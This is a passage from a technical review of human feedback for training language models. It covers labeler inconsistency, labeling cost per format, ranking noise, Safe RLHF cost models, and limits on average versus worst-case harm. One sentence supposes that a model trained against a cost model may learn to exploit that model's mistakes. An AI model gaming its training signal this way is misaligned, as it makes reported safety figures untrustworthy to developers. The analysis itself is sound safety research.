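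The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm as very harmful therefore counts as consistent, while someone who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones may not. That could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Filtering by this measure would make the line stricter whether or not it made the labels more reliable.

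Ratings of reworded prompts give more direct evidence of unreliability. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. A personal threshold can't explain such differences, because it would affect both ratings equally.

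Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't screen for it. Traits can still affect where people draw the line. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite earlier work showing that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which language they label toxic. A change in the mix of annotators could move the pooled line even if no individual's standard changed.

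### Shared working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on changes within the same person. They suggest that long exposure to distressing material, or other sustained pressure, could change what a labeler rewards. If these shifts were independent and centered on a stable preference, a large dataset would average them out. But labelers who work under the same conditions may all shift in the same direction, in which case more labels would make the average more precise without removing the bias.

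Correlated errors also reduce the information in the labels. If the errors of any two labelers have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ labels are worth $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 labels are worth about nine. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a plan for testing this hypothesis but haven't yet measured the effect.

Their argument is about pairwise comparisons, but acceptance labels are more sensitive to the labeler's state. A tired labeler who becomes equally harsh toward every response may accept fewer of them but still ranks them in the same order. Comparisons change only if the labeler's state changes which qualities matter to them, for example by making warm, reassuring answers more appealing.

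### Comparisons conflict too

Annotators also disagree when they compare responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most conflicts came from differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, or from prompts that allowed several readings. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of the conflicts, respectively.

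It is easier to write a specific rule for safety than for taste. A developer can write that an answer about ibuprofen fails if it omits a known interaction, but can't specify how much explanation everyone will like. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend concrete rubrics with examples, though they didn't test them. A list of rules isn't enough on its own. Dai and colleagues gave labelers 14 categories of harm and told them to call a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of them, yet agreement on safety was no higher than on helpfulness.

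The drift experiments suggest that raters also need feedback. Asking people to be consistent didn't work, but telling them after each answer where the line was brought their standards together. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, people drew the line between blue and purple in different places without feedback and in nearly the same place with it. Wang and Pananjady note a similar method in standardized essay grading, where graders occasionally receive calibration essays and get feedback when their scores deviate. Epping and colleagues' results also suggest that the check items should include plenty of failures, even when failures are rare in the real work.

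A developer could also show labelers a just-acceptable answer next to each new response and ask whether the new one is at least as safe. Labelers would then compare each response with a fixed standard that they don't have to remember. In one of Wang and Pananjady's tests, 50 workers saw a small circle, three large ones, and then a circle slightly bigger than the first. Half of them misremembered which of the two was bigger, although the difference would have been easy to see side by side. Of the 25 who remembered correctly, 16 had still scored the bigger circle no higher than the smaller one.

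## What each kind of feedback costs the labeler

Developers pay for labelers' time, so they should compare formats by information per minute, not per answer. A labeler first reads the responses, which takes equally long whatever the question is, and then decides. If each of $m$ responses takes $\rho$ seconds to read and the decision takes $D$ seconds, an answer with information $I$ yields

$$\frac{I}{m\rho+D}$$

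per second. Ranking four responses instead of picking the best raises $D$ but leaves $m\rho$ alone, so the extra places are cheap when the responses are long and expensive when they are short. The gain also depends on accuracy, because $I$ falls if labelers make more mistakes as the list grows.

### How long labelers take

Annotators spend most of their time reading when responses are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they took 419 seconds to say which of two long responses was better. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, that rose only 9%, to 455 seconds. Spoken explanations add far more time. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed just under a minute for each categorical judgment of helpfulness or harmlessness, and about five more minutes to talk through their reasons.

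Comparing two outputs is often quicker than scoring one, but how much quicker depends on the material. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had been instructed to write at three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three possible pairs of outputs or scored each output against a detailed rubric. The median time was 1.92 minutes to compare a pair and 4.73 minutes to score an output. Comparing two unfamiliar outputs would take longer, because each output appeared in two of the three pairs and lawyers had therefore already read some of the outputs they were comparing.

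Lawyers comparing two outputs chose the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores favored it 54.2% of the time. But the better outputs were usually longer. From 300 further comparisons in which the better output was shorter, Yang and colleagues estimate that length is associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. That leaves an advantage of roughly 6 percentage points out of 17, not far above the 4 points for rubric scores. However, rubric scores may also favor length, and a longer legal answer may really be better.

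The results differ for simpler material. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a very small study, comparing paintings took 10.7 seconds and rating one took 27.3 seconds. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference between the time taken to compare image captions and to rate them. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading.

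*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured how annotation time changes with the number of outputs on the screen. Professional translators marked the errors in English-to-Japanese translations and gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. The last two columns of the table give the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation, and the average score of the ten systems tested.

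| Translations on screen | Seconds per translation | Seconds for the whole set | Gap between annotators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 78 | 20.0 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 111 | 19.0 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 161 | 17.0 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 237 | 19.0 | 76.8 |

Showing three translations together saved 31% of the time per translation and gave the best agreement. The second translation added 33 seconds to the set, but the fourth added 76, so the saving has a limit. Some of the saving may come from less thorough work, because annotators marked 1.9 errors per translation when they saw one at a time and 1.3 to 1.6 when they saw several.

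The same systems scored 4 to 7 points higher on average when their translations appeared in groups, even though the scale had written definitions, with 0 to 20 meaning "not acceptable". A developer who sets a pass mark using responses scored in isolation and then switches to scoring them in groups will pass more responses, even if quality stays the same.

None of these studies timed all three formats (a best-only choice, a full ranking and an accept-or-reject verdict) on the same responses, so any comparison of how long they take relies on some assumed times.

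### Are the lower places as reliable as the first?

The earlier information formula assumes that labelers choose the seventh-best response as carefully as the best. Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, tested this on about 300 Stockholm bus commuters, who ranked nine hypothetical options in each of three experiments. In their model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is the option's utility and $\lambda$ is a scale factor. The factor is 1 for first place and can differ for each later place, with 0.5 meaning twice as much noise.

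| Place | Service levels | Bus stops | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Information is proportional to $\lambda^2$, so these factors greatly reduce the value of a long ranking. With the factors in the table, a full ranking of nine equally good responses is worth 5.3, 3.9 or 3.2 independent comparisons instead of 12.3. The top three places then provide 67% to 82% of the full ranking's information, compared with 42% under equal reliability.

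Ignoring the factors also distorts the utility estimates. In the vehicle experiment, the estimated effect of a 20% higher fare was −0.58 when Bradley and Daly treated all places in the ranking alike and −2.15 when they allowed for the extra noise. The relative importance of the features also changed, so rescaling the estimates afterward would not correct them.

In 1987, the economists Jerry Hausman and Paul Ruud observed that estimated utilities often shrink steadily as the analyst includes lower-ranked options, according to *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014). The usual explanation is that ranking is hard work, and people find it easier to say what they like best.

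Yan and Yoo show that second-place choices can look noisier than first-place choices even when nobody ranks carelessly. In their example, people rank three options exactly as they perceive them, but the noise in their perceptions is normally distributed instead of Gumbel. If the worst option has utility 0, a Plackett–Luce fit to the first places gives the other two utilities of 2.33 and 1.30, while a fit to the full rankings gives 1.97 and 0.95. The ranking probabilities in the example imply a scale factor of about two thirds for second place, which is within the range that Bradley and Daly measured. The shape of the noise matters for rankings because only Gumbel noise makes the choice for each place independent of the order of the options ranked above it.

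Bradley and Daly had tested whether their method alone could cause the drop in scale factors. They simulated rankings with constant noise and found no drop. But they drew the noise from a Gumbel distribution, so the test can't rule out Yan and Yoo's explanation. Yan and Yoo's example has only three options and doesn't show that the shape of the noise could lower the factor to 0.2. Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, attribute the drop to the model rather than to the people, and argue that a model with normal noise makes better use of rankings.

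If the model assumes the wrong noise, a better model can recover some of the information in the lower places of the ranking, but if labelers stop paying attention, that information is missing from the data. In both cases, a reward model fitted to full rankings with the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss will understate the gaps between responses.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that ranking $K$ items at once can cut the number of questions by a factor proportional to $K$, but warn that this gain may be an artifact of the Plackett–Luce model. Suppose a list contains two copies of A and two of B, and each copy of A is paired with a different copy of B. The model counts these pairs as two independent comparisons of A with B. A real labeler who prefers A will almost certainly put both copies of A first, so the ranking provides only as much evidence as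 one comparison. Responses from one language model are often nearly identical, so even careful rankings of them probably carry less information than Plackett–Luce implies.

Answers to pairwise questions also get noisier as people answer more of them. In a second study, Bradley and Daly gave 234 train travelers about 13 pairwise choices each. The scale factor, which falls as answers get noisier, was about 0.7 of its second-choice value by the eighth choice and below 0.4 of it by the twelfth and thirteenth. (The second choice is the baseline because the first was an obvious warm-up.) Replacing one long ranking with many pairs therefore doesn't avoid fatigue.

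### One hour of labeling

The four responses in the running example show how reading time and noise combine. The assumed times are 30 seconds to read each response and 10 seconds for each choice or accept-or-reject verdict. A full ranking needs three choices, so it takes 150 seconds. The noisier case uses scale factors of 0.63 for second place and 0.51 for third, the averages from Bradley and Daly's three experiments. The table shows how many comparisons between equally good responses an hour's answers are worth.

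| Format | Seconds per answer | Worth per hour, all places equally reliable | Worth per hour, lower places noisier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, chosen at random | 70 | 37 | 37 |
| Best only | 130 | 34 | 34 |
| Top two, in order | 140 | 59 | 44 |
| Full ranking | 150 | 74 | 47 |
| Best only, plus a verdict on each response | 170 | 26 | 26 |
| Full ranking, plus a verdict on each response | 190 | 58 | 37 |

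The noise cuts the full ranking's advantage over the top two from 25% to 6%, and even that depends on the last choice being quick. If separating the last two responses took 30 seconds instead of 10, the full ranking would be worth 42 comparisons an hour, fewer than the top two. The last choice may still be worth the labeler's time if the reward model has to detect bad answers.

Reading time matters as much as noise when choosing between a full ranking of four responses and a ranking of only the top two. If every place in the ranking is equally reliable, a full ranking is a better use of labelers' time when reading all four responses takes more than about 10 seconds. If the lower places are noisier, that threshold rises to about 53 seconds. Full rankings therefore suit long answers to medical questions better than one-line replies.

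The rows with verdicts look inefficient because the table counts only comparisons and leaves out what verdicts reveal about the differences between responses. But only these rows locate the responses relative to the acceptability threshold. If the utility differences were already known, an hour of verdicts in either format would estimate the overall level of the set relative to that threshold with a standard error of about 0.25. A developer who needs both kinds of information should add verdicts to a full ranking rather than a best-only choice, because the labeler has already read all the responses and the hour is as informative as an hour of pairs, even if the lower places are noisy. This assumes that verdicts are as reliable as first choices and that their errors are independent, which is optimistic when the same person gives all the answers in one sitting.

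### Graded comparisons and ties

Asking labelers how much better one response is than another adds detail without adding reading. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn each grade into a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie, and train the reward model to predict that number as if it were the probability of preferring the first response. They criticize the waste of existing grades, as when Meta's Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest.

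They trained two small reward models on labels with different numbers of levels. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. But on held-out examples from the training dataset, accuracy differed by less than one point across the four kinds of label.

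Liu and colleagues generated their labels with another reward model rather than people, in a way that favors finer grades. If 80% of people prefer the first response, the three-level label is "better" with probability 0.6 and "tie" with probability 0.4, which averages 0.8 when a tie counts as 0.5. This label has a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for a plain win-or-lose label, so one three-level label is worth about 2.7 plain ones. A human labeler could match this only by knowing roughly how other people would vote. Liu and colleagues propose telling labelers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree, but they didn't test whether labelers can judge that. A labeler who says "slightly better" about every close call, whatever others think, would give much less information.

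Another experiment kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter, half or three quarters of the ordinary comparisons with ties raised accuracy on held-out data from the same source by 0.4 to 1.7 points, but had no consistent effect on RewardBench. When all the examples were ties, accuracy fell to 50% or less, because a model that gives every response the same score fits that data perfectly.

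*FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese site, similar to Chatbot Arena, where human users can vote that a response is "better" or "much better", still with a single click.

| Vote | Chatbot Arena sample | FlagEval-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| One response preferred | 64.1% | 85.1% |
| Tie | 18.8% | 8.6% |
| Both bad | 17.2% | 6.3% |

Zheng and colleagues think the extra grade most likely caused the difference. That is plausible for ties, because a user who sees a slight difference no longer has to choose between exaggerating it and denying it. But the two sites also differ in their users, languages, prompts and models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the buttons. If the extra grade also reduced "both bad" votes, some information was lost, because a user who picks the slightly better of two unacceptable answers no longer reports that both are unacceptable.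 A separate question about acceptability would preserve that information. Ignoring the grades made no notable difference to the ranking of models here.

### Letting labelers skip

A labeler who can't tell two responses apart can skip the question or guess. Skipping gives better data than guessing if it is unrelated to the quality of the responses. Suppose labelers can't judge 30 of 100 nearly equal pairs. If they skip those pairs, the developer has 70 good answers. If they guess, every estimated difference shrinks by 30%, and the 100 answers carry only as much information as $100\times0.7^2=49$ good ones. Skipping also saves the time spent deciding. But if labelers skip responses because the responses are bad, the remaining data are biased in the ways described earlier.

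Pay can encourage the wrong choice both before and after a labeler reads the responses. If a developer pays $1 per completed ranking, a labeler earns $24 an hour on rankings that take 150 seconds, but only $12 an hour on prompts with long responses that take 300 seconds. The labeler therefore gains by skipping those prompts before reading, which leaves the dataset with too few long answers. Once the labeler has spent two minutes reading, skipping forfeits the dollar, so guessing pays better. Paying for time, including time spent on skipped prompts, removes both incentives but gives labelers a reason to skip hard decisions and perhaps to read slowly.

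In JudgmentBench, lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise. But they had to alternate between comparisons and rubrics no matter how many tasks they skipped, so they couldn't avoid the slower format by skipping.

A labeler can also skip part of a ranking. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, warn that using complete rankings can substantially bias the estimates when some people cannot rank every item. Their model estimates how many places people can rank reliably and corrects the bias. It is more precise than using first choices alone if at least some people can rank more than one item.

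Letting labelers mark ties in the middle of a ranking also avoids forced guesses. Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, handle such ties by adding up the probabilities of the possible orders, as with an unordered top two. If a labeler puts A first, ties B and C, and puts D last, the answer has probability 0.325, the sum for the two orders A-B-C-D and A-C-B-D. This assumes the labeler has an order in mind for B and C but didn't report it. If the labeler meant that the two are equally good, the calculation ignores evidence that their utilities are close, so the form should offer "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate answers.

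## Training a model to stay on the acceptable side

An acceptability label protects users only if it changes what the language model writes. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known method for training a model with these labels. Their labelers marked each response as safe or unsafe, considering 14 categories of harm. They also ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each prompt had three to six responses, so there were three to 15 pairs per prompt.

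The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The safety labels and the harmlessness comparisons together trained a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is, with zero as the line between safe and unsafe. Suppose labelers judge response $i$ to be more harmful than response $j$, and let $s$ be +1 for an unsafe label and −1 for a safe one. The loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma(c_i-c_j)-\log\sigma(s_i c_i)-\log\sigma(s_j c_j).$$

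The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for a pair. The other two terms push the cost of an unsafe response above zero and the cost of a safe one below it. Dai and colleagues interpret them as comparisons with a virtual response that has a cost of exactly zero. An unsafe label means "more harmful than the virtual response", which nobody has to write. The virtual response serves the same purpose as the outside option, with the sign reversed. If we treat a rejection in the running example as an unsafe label, the costs of A, B, C and D are −1.39, −0.69, 0 and 0.69.

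The cost is therefore the log-odds that a labeler calls the response unsafe, not how much damage the response would do. An insult that everyone recognizes can have a higher cost than a dangerous dose that only some labelers notice. The harmlessness comparisons don't fully correct this, because they also measure differences relative to the noise in labelers' answers.

The final cost model, trained on data from three rounds, agreed with the safety labels on 85.83% of test responses and with the harmlessness comparisons on 70.44% of pairs. The first round's cost model had agreed with the safety labels on 95.62% of responses in its own test. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, which may explain the drop.

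### The limit and its multiplier

Dai and colleagues first state their goal as maximizing helpfulness while keeping every response's cost at or below zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limit the average cost instead. The limit $\tau$ was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

Training then maximizes helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times cost, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the price of harm. The algorithm keeps a moving average $\bar c$ of recent costs and adjusts the price as it goes:

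$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda(\bar c-\tau).$$

For example, with a step size $\alpha$ of 0.04, an average cost of −1 and a limit of −3, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 1.08. Once the average cost falls below the limit, the multiplier shrinks and helpfulness counts for more.

Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in only two ways. The safe answer has a helpfulness of 0 and a cost of −2, and the unsafe answer has a helpfulness of 2 and a cost of 2. The reference model gives each equally often, and the penalty for moving away from it has strength $\beta=1$. The best model then gives the unsafe answer with probability $\sigma(2-4\lambda)$:

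| Multiplier | Unsafe answers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 12% | −1.52 |
| 2 | 0.2% | −1.99 |

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average cost of the best model never rises as the multiplier grows, so a developer can find the right multiplier by binary search. But in this example, a limit of zero leads to a multiplier of 0.5, which makes half of the answers unsafe. A limit of −1 would still allow a quarter to be unsafe.

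In practice, Safe RLHF did much better than this. Three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, produced the fall in harmful responses mentioned earlier, from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the model's rating rose by 238 Elo points for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness, which correspond to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons with the original model. Safe RLHF also did better than fixed penalty weights for harm, of which Dai and colleagues tried seven between 0.01 and 100.

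The improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also added new labels, and the later rounds added harder prompts and a stricter limit. The 2.45% is an average over one set of prompts, so the rate of harmful responses could be higher on other prompts.

### Do comparisons push safe responses over the line?

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the comparisons were necessary. Training with a plain safety classifier's scores as costs improved harmlessness much less than training with the combined cost model. One likely reason is that separating two clearly unsafe responses does little to reduce a classifier's training loss, so its scores give the language model little indication of which response is less harmful.

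Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, instead train their cost model only on labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. They argue that $K$ responses have $K$ labels but $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so the comparisons outweigh the labels as $K$ grows. A comparison between two safe responses raises the cost of the worse one, and enough of these comparisons could push its cost above zero, which would classify it as unsafe.

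Their example has two responses that are both labeled safe. Response 1 has a fixed cost of $c_1=-0.9$, and $N$ comparisons find response 2 slightly more harmful. The part of the loss that depends on $c_2$ is

$$-N\log\sigma(c_2-c_1)-K\log\sigma(-c_2),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(c_2)=\frac{N}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{c_2-c_1}}.$$

Five responses make ten pairs, so $N/K=2$. The solution is then $c_2\approx0.12$, which puts a safe response on the unsafe side. Pandit and colleagues round their figures to 0.1, and the algebra is correct.

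However, this isn't the loss that Safe RLHF uses. In Dai and colleagues' loss, every pair brings both of its labels with it, so $N$ comparisons also bring $N$ labels for response 2. Pandit and colleagues write the loss this way themselves in their next appendix. The part that depends on $c_2$ becomes

$$N\left[-\log\sigma(c_2-c_1)-\log\sigma(-c_2)\right],$$

and its derivative is zero when

$$\sigma(c_2)=\sigma(c_1-c_2),\qquad\text{so}\qquad c_2=\frac{c_1}{2}=-0.45.$$

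$N$ cancels, so response 2 stays on the safe side however many comparisons there are.

The example also treats all ten pairs as comparisons between responses 1 and 2, although only one of them is. But the conclusion also holds for complete sets if each cost can move freely and no response labeled safe ranks as more harmful than one labeled unsafe. Suppose the highest cost among the safe responses is above zero. Whenever the response with that cost is the more harmful of a pair, the other response is also safe and has a cost no higher. The comparison then pushes the first response's cost up with a slope of at most 1/2, while the label pushes it down with a slope of more than 1/2. In its other pairs, both terms push its cost down, so the cost can't settle above zero.

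Pandit and colleagues would be right to worry if a developer counted each label only once. If response 2 were ranked as more harmful than four other safe responses whose costs were fixed at −0.9, its cost would settle at about 0.70. Developers who mix labels and comparisons should therefore check how their code weights the two.

A second example in the same paper is also wrong. It gives a safe response a cost of −0.92 and an unsafe one a cost of 2.61, but enters the safe response as the more harmful of the two. It then calculates a loss of 12.2, which makes correct scores appear heavily penalized. With the responses in the correct order, the loss is only 0.44.

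The experiments make a better case against Safe RLHF's cost model than the algebra does. Pandit and colleagues generated responses to 1,000 prompts with Safe RLHF and with their own model, scored them with both cost models, and had human experts check the results:

| Responses from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Passed, but unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Labels only | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
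| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Labels only | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |

Safe RLHF's cost model rejected at least 628 responses from Safe RLHF's own language model that the experts considered safe. Pandit and colleagues think the cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. For example, it flagged an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith.

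That doesn't show that comparisons caused the problem, because the two cost models had different base models and different training data. The label-only model learned from 2,500 examples chosen partly to include harmless responses with alarming words, so its training closely matched the test. A fair test would be to train two cost models on the same data, one with the comparison term and one without. Without that test, there is no good reason to discard comparisons, which provide most of the information about how to rank responses that nearly everyone accepts. But the developer should check the position of zero against fresh human labels.

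### What a limit on average cost allows

Limits on the average cost, on the share of unsafe responses and on every single response are very different promises. The following three models have the same average cost:

| Model | Costs of its responses | Average cost | Share unsafe | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All −1 | −1 | 0% | −1 |
| 2 | 95% at −2, 5% at 18 | −1 | 5% | 18 |
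| 3 | 50% at −4, 50% at 2 | −1 | 50% | 2 |

A limit of zero on the average cost allows all three models. A 10% limit on the share of unsafe responses rules out model 3 but allows model 2, whose failures are much worse. Only a limit on every response rules out both models 2 and 3. In the running example, a model that writes A, B, C and D equally often meets the average-cost limit with an average of −0.35, although labelers reject 42.5% of its responses.

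*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation", because very safe responses make up for unsafe ones in the average. In the paper's experiments, Safe RLHF training brought the average cost of a three-billion-parameter Llama model down to −6.92, far below the limit of zero, but only 76.74% of the model's responses had a cost of zero or less.

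They fix this by penalizing only the positive part of each cost, $\max(c,0)$, so that very safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. The multiplier never falls, and it keeps rising until no unsafe responses remain or it reaches a cap. In the example with two possible answers, the unsafe share becomes $\sigma(2-2\lambda)$, which is 50% at $\lambda=1$ and 0.2% at $\lambda=4$. On the Llama model, the share of safe responses rose to 91.46%, and helpfulness was slightly higher than before training.

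Those percentages come from the same cost model that guided the training, so the language model may have learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes. Both figures were much lower when GPT-4 judged responses to a mostly different set of prompts. It rated 68.60% of the new method's responses safe, compared with 45.91% for Safe RLHF.

Neither result comes close to making every response safe. A language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to any text, so training alone can't guarantee that every response stays within a limit.

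Despite its name, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* doesn't guarantee this either. Pandit and colleagues state that their method limits the average cost, not the cost of each response. They prove that if rewards are never negative, a fixed penalty of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the average within $\epsilon$ of the limit, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the penalty has to be twice as large. With nonnegative rewards, $R_{\max}=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the penalty would be at least 1,000. In their experiments, a penalty of only 30 made many responses much less helpful, so they use a moderate value.

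Their cost does have the advantage of being a probability between 0 and 1, so a very safe response can offset only a little harm. If the average cost is at most 0.05, no more than one response in ten can have a cost above 0.5.

### Limits on the worst responses

Several papers from 2026 try to control more than the average. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits the share of failures when a developer fine-tunes a model on new data. The method uses prompts with known safe answers and measures how much fine-tuning lowers each answer's log-probability. The main experiments aim for no more than 5% of the answers to lose more than 0.1 in log-probability, a fall in probability of about 10%.

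Counting failures gives training no slope to follow, because a small change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a smoother quantity that is never smaller. If $\Delta$ is the loss in log-probability, each answer contributes

$$\max\big(1+10(\Delta-0.1),\,0\big)=\max(10\Delta,\,0).$$

With these settings, keeping the average contribution below 5% means keeping the average of the positive losses below 0.005. This still limits only an average, but improvements can't offset losses in it, much as in Peng and colleagues' method. The limit implies that at most 5% of the answers lose more than 0.1. However, training estimates the average from small batches, so the true average can still exceed the limit.

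The limit is also relative to the model before fine-tuning. If that model already gave dangerous advice about ibuprofen, the fine-tuned model can keep giving it without breaking the limit.

Another approach focuses on the worst responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. For a model that writes A, B, C and D equally often, the average cost is −0.35 over all responses, 0.35 over the worst half and 0.69 over the worst quarter. If the average cost of the worst 1% is zero or less, fewer than 1% of responses can have a cost above zero, so a limit on CVaR also limits the share of unsafe responses. Liu and colleagues train a model to make its worst responses as good as possible, rather than imposing such a limit, and let the user choose what fraction counts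 as the worst.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of costs. They sort the responses of the new model and of a reference model from lowest to highest cost and compare them at each position. Ideally, the new model has the lower cost everywhere, including among the worst responses. The method, called RAD, requires the total improvement to reach a set amount:

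$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost below which a share $q$ of the responses fall.

This condition counts the positions where the new model is better and ignores those where it is worse. Suppose every response of the reference model has a cost of 0, and the new model's responses have a cost of −20 in 90% of cases and 30 in the rest. The integral is 18, which meets the experiments' requirement of $\kappa=10$, even though the new model's worst responses are far more harmful than the reference model's. Any model whose average cost is lower by $\kappa$ meets the condition, so without extra weight on the worst responses, the condition is looser than a limit on the average. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the new model not to be worse at any position that counts, but the condition doesn't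 enforce this.

The results fit that reading. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for RAD with all the weight on the most harmful responses. The difference was smaller when an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. The version of RAD that put all the weight on the most harmful responses won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9%, and tied the rest. Extra weight on those responses probably helps, but the gain is modest.

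RAD's cost model also learns only from comparisons, so the zero point on its scale is arbitrary and doesn't represent a labeler's judgment that a response is safe. The 97% is the share of responses that score below that point.

### A safety test on held-out prompts

None of these training methods checks whether the finished model meets its limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add that check. They set some prompts aside and train a candidate model on the others, using a stricter limit than necessary so that the candidate is likely to pass. The candidate then answers the $m$ held-out prompts, and the cost model scores its responses. From the average score $\bar c$ and the standard deviation $s$, they calculate an upper confidence bound on the true average cost:

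$$U=\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $t$ comes from Student's $t$-distribution, and the developer accepts a risk $\delta$ of releasing a model that exceeds the limit. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

Model 2 from the earlier table has an average cost of −1, a standard deviation of 4.36 and severe failures in 5% of its responses. With $\delta=0.1$ and a limit of zero, a sample of 25 prompts with the same average and spread gives an upper bound of 0.15, so the model fails. With 4,000 prompts, the bound is −0.91 and the model passes. More data makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't make severe failures any less frequent.

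The experiments give limited support to the statistical claim. In 30 trials with a small model and $\delta=0.1$, the algorithm never returned a model whose average modeled cost was too high, which is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. The formula assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption when the sample is small and failures are rare and severe.

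The test also needs fresh prompts each time. A developer who keeps retraining until a candidate passes on the same prompts will eventually get a pass by chance. If ten unsafe candidates each had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 65%.

A more basic problem is that comparisons don't determine where zero should be on the cost scale. Chittepu and colleagues deliberately leave out Safe RLHF's safety labels and train the cost model only on comparisons. Adding 5 to the cost of every response would leave the model's predictions about comparisons unchanged, but could turn a pass into a failure. The confidence bound is valid for the model's scores, but the test needs safety labels from people to establish that the responses are acceptable.

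### What 3,000 responses without a failure show

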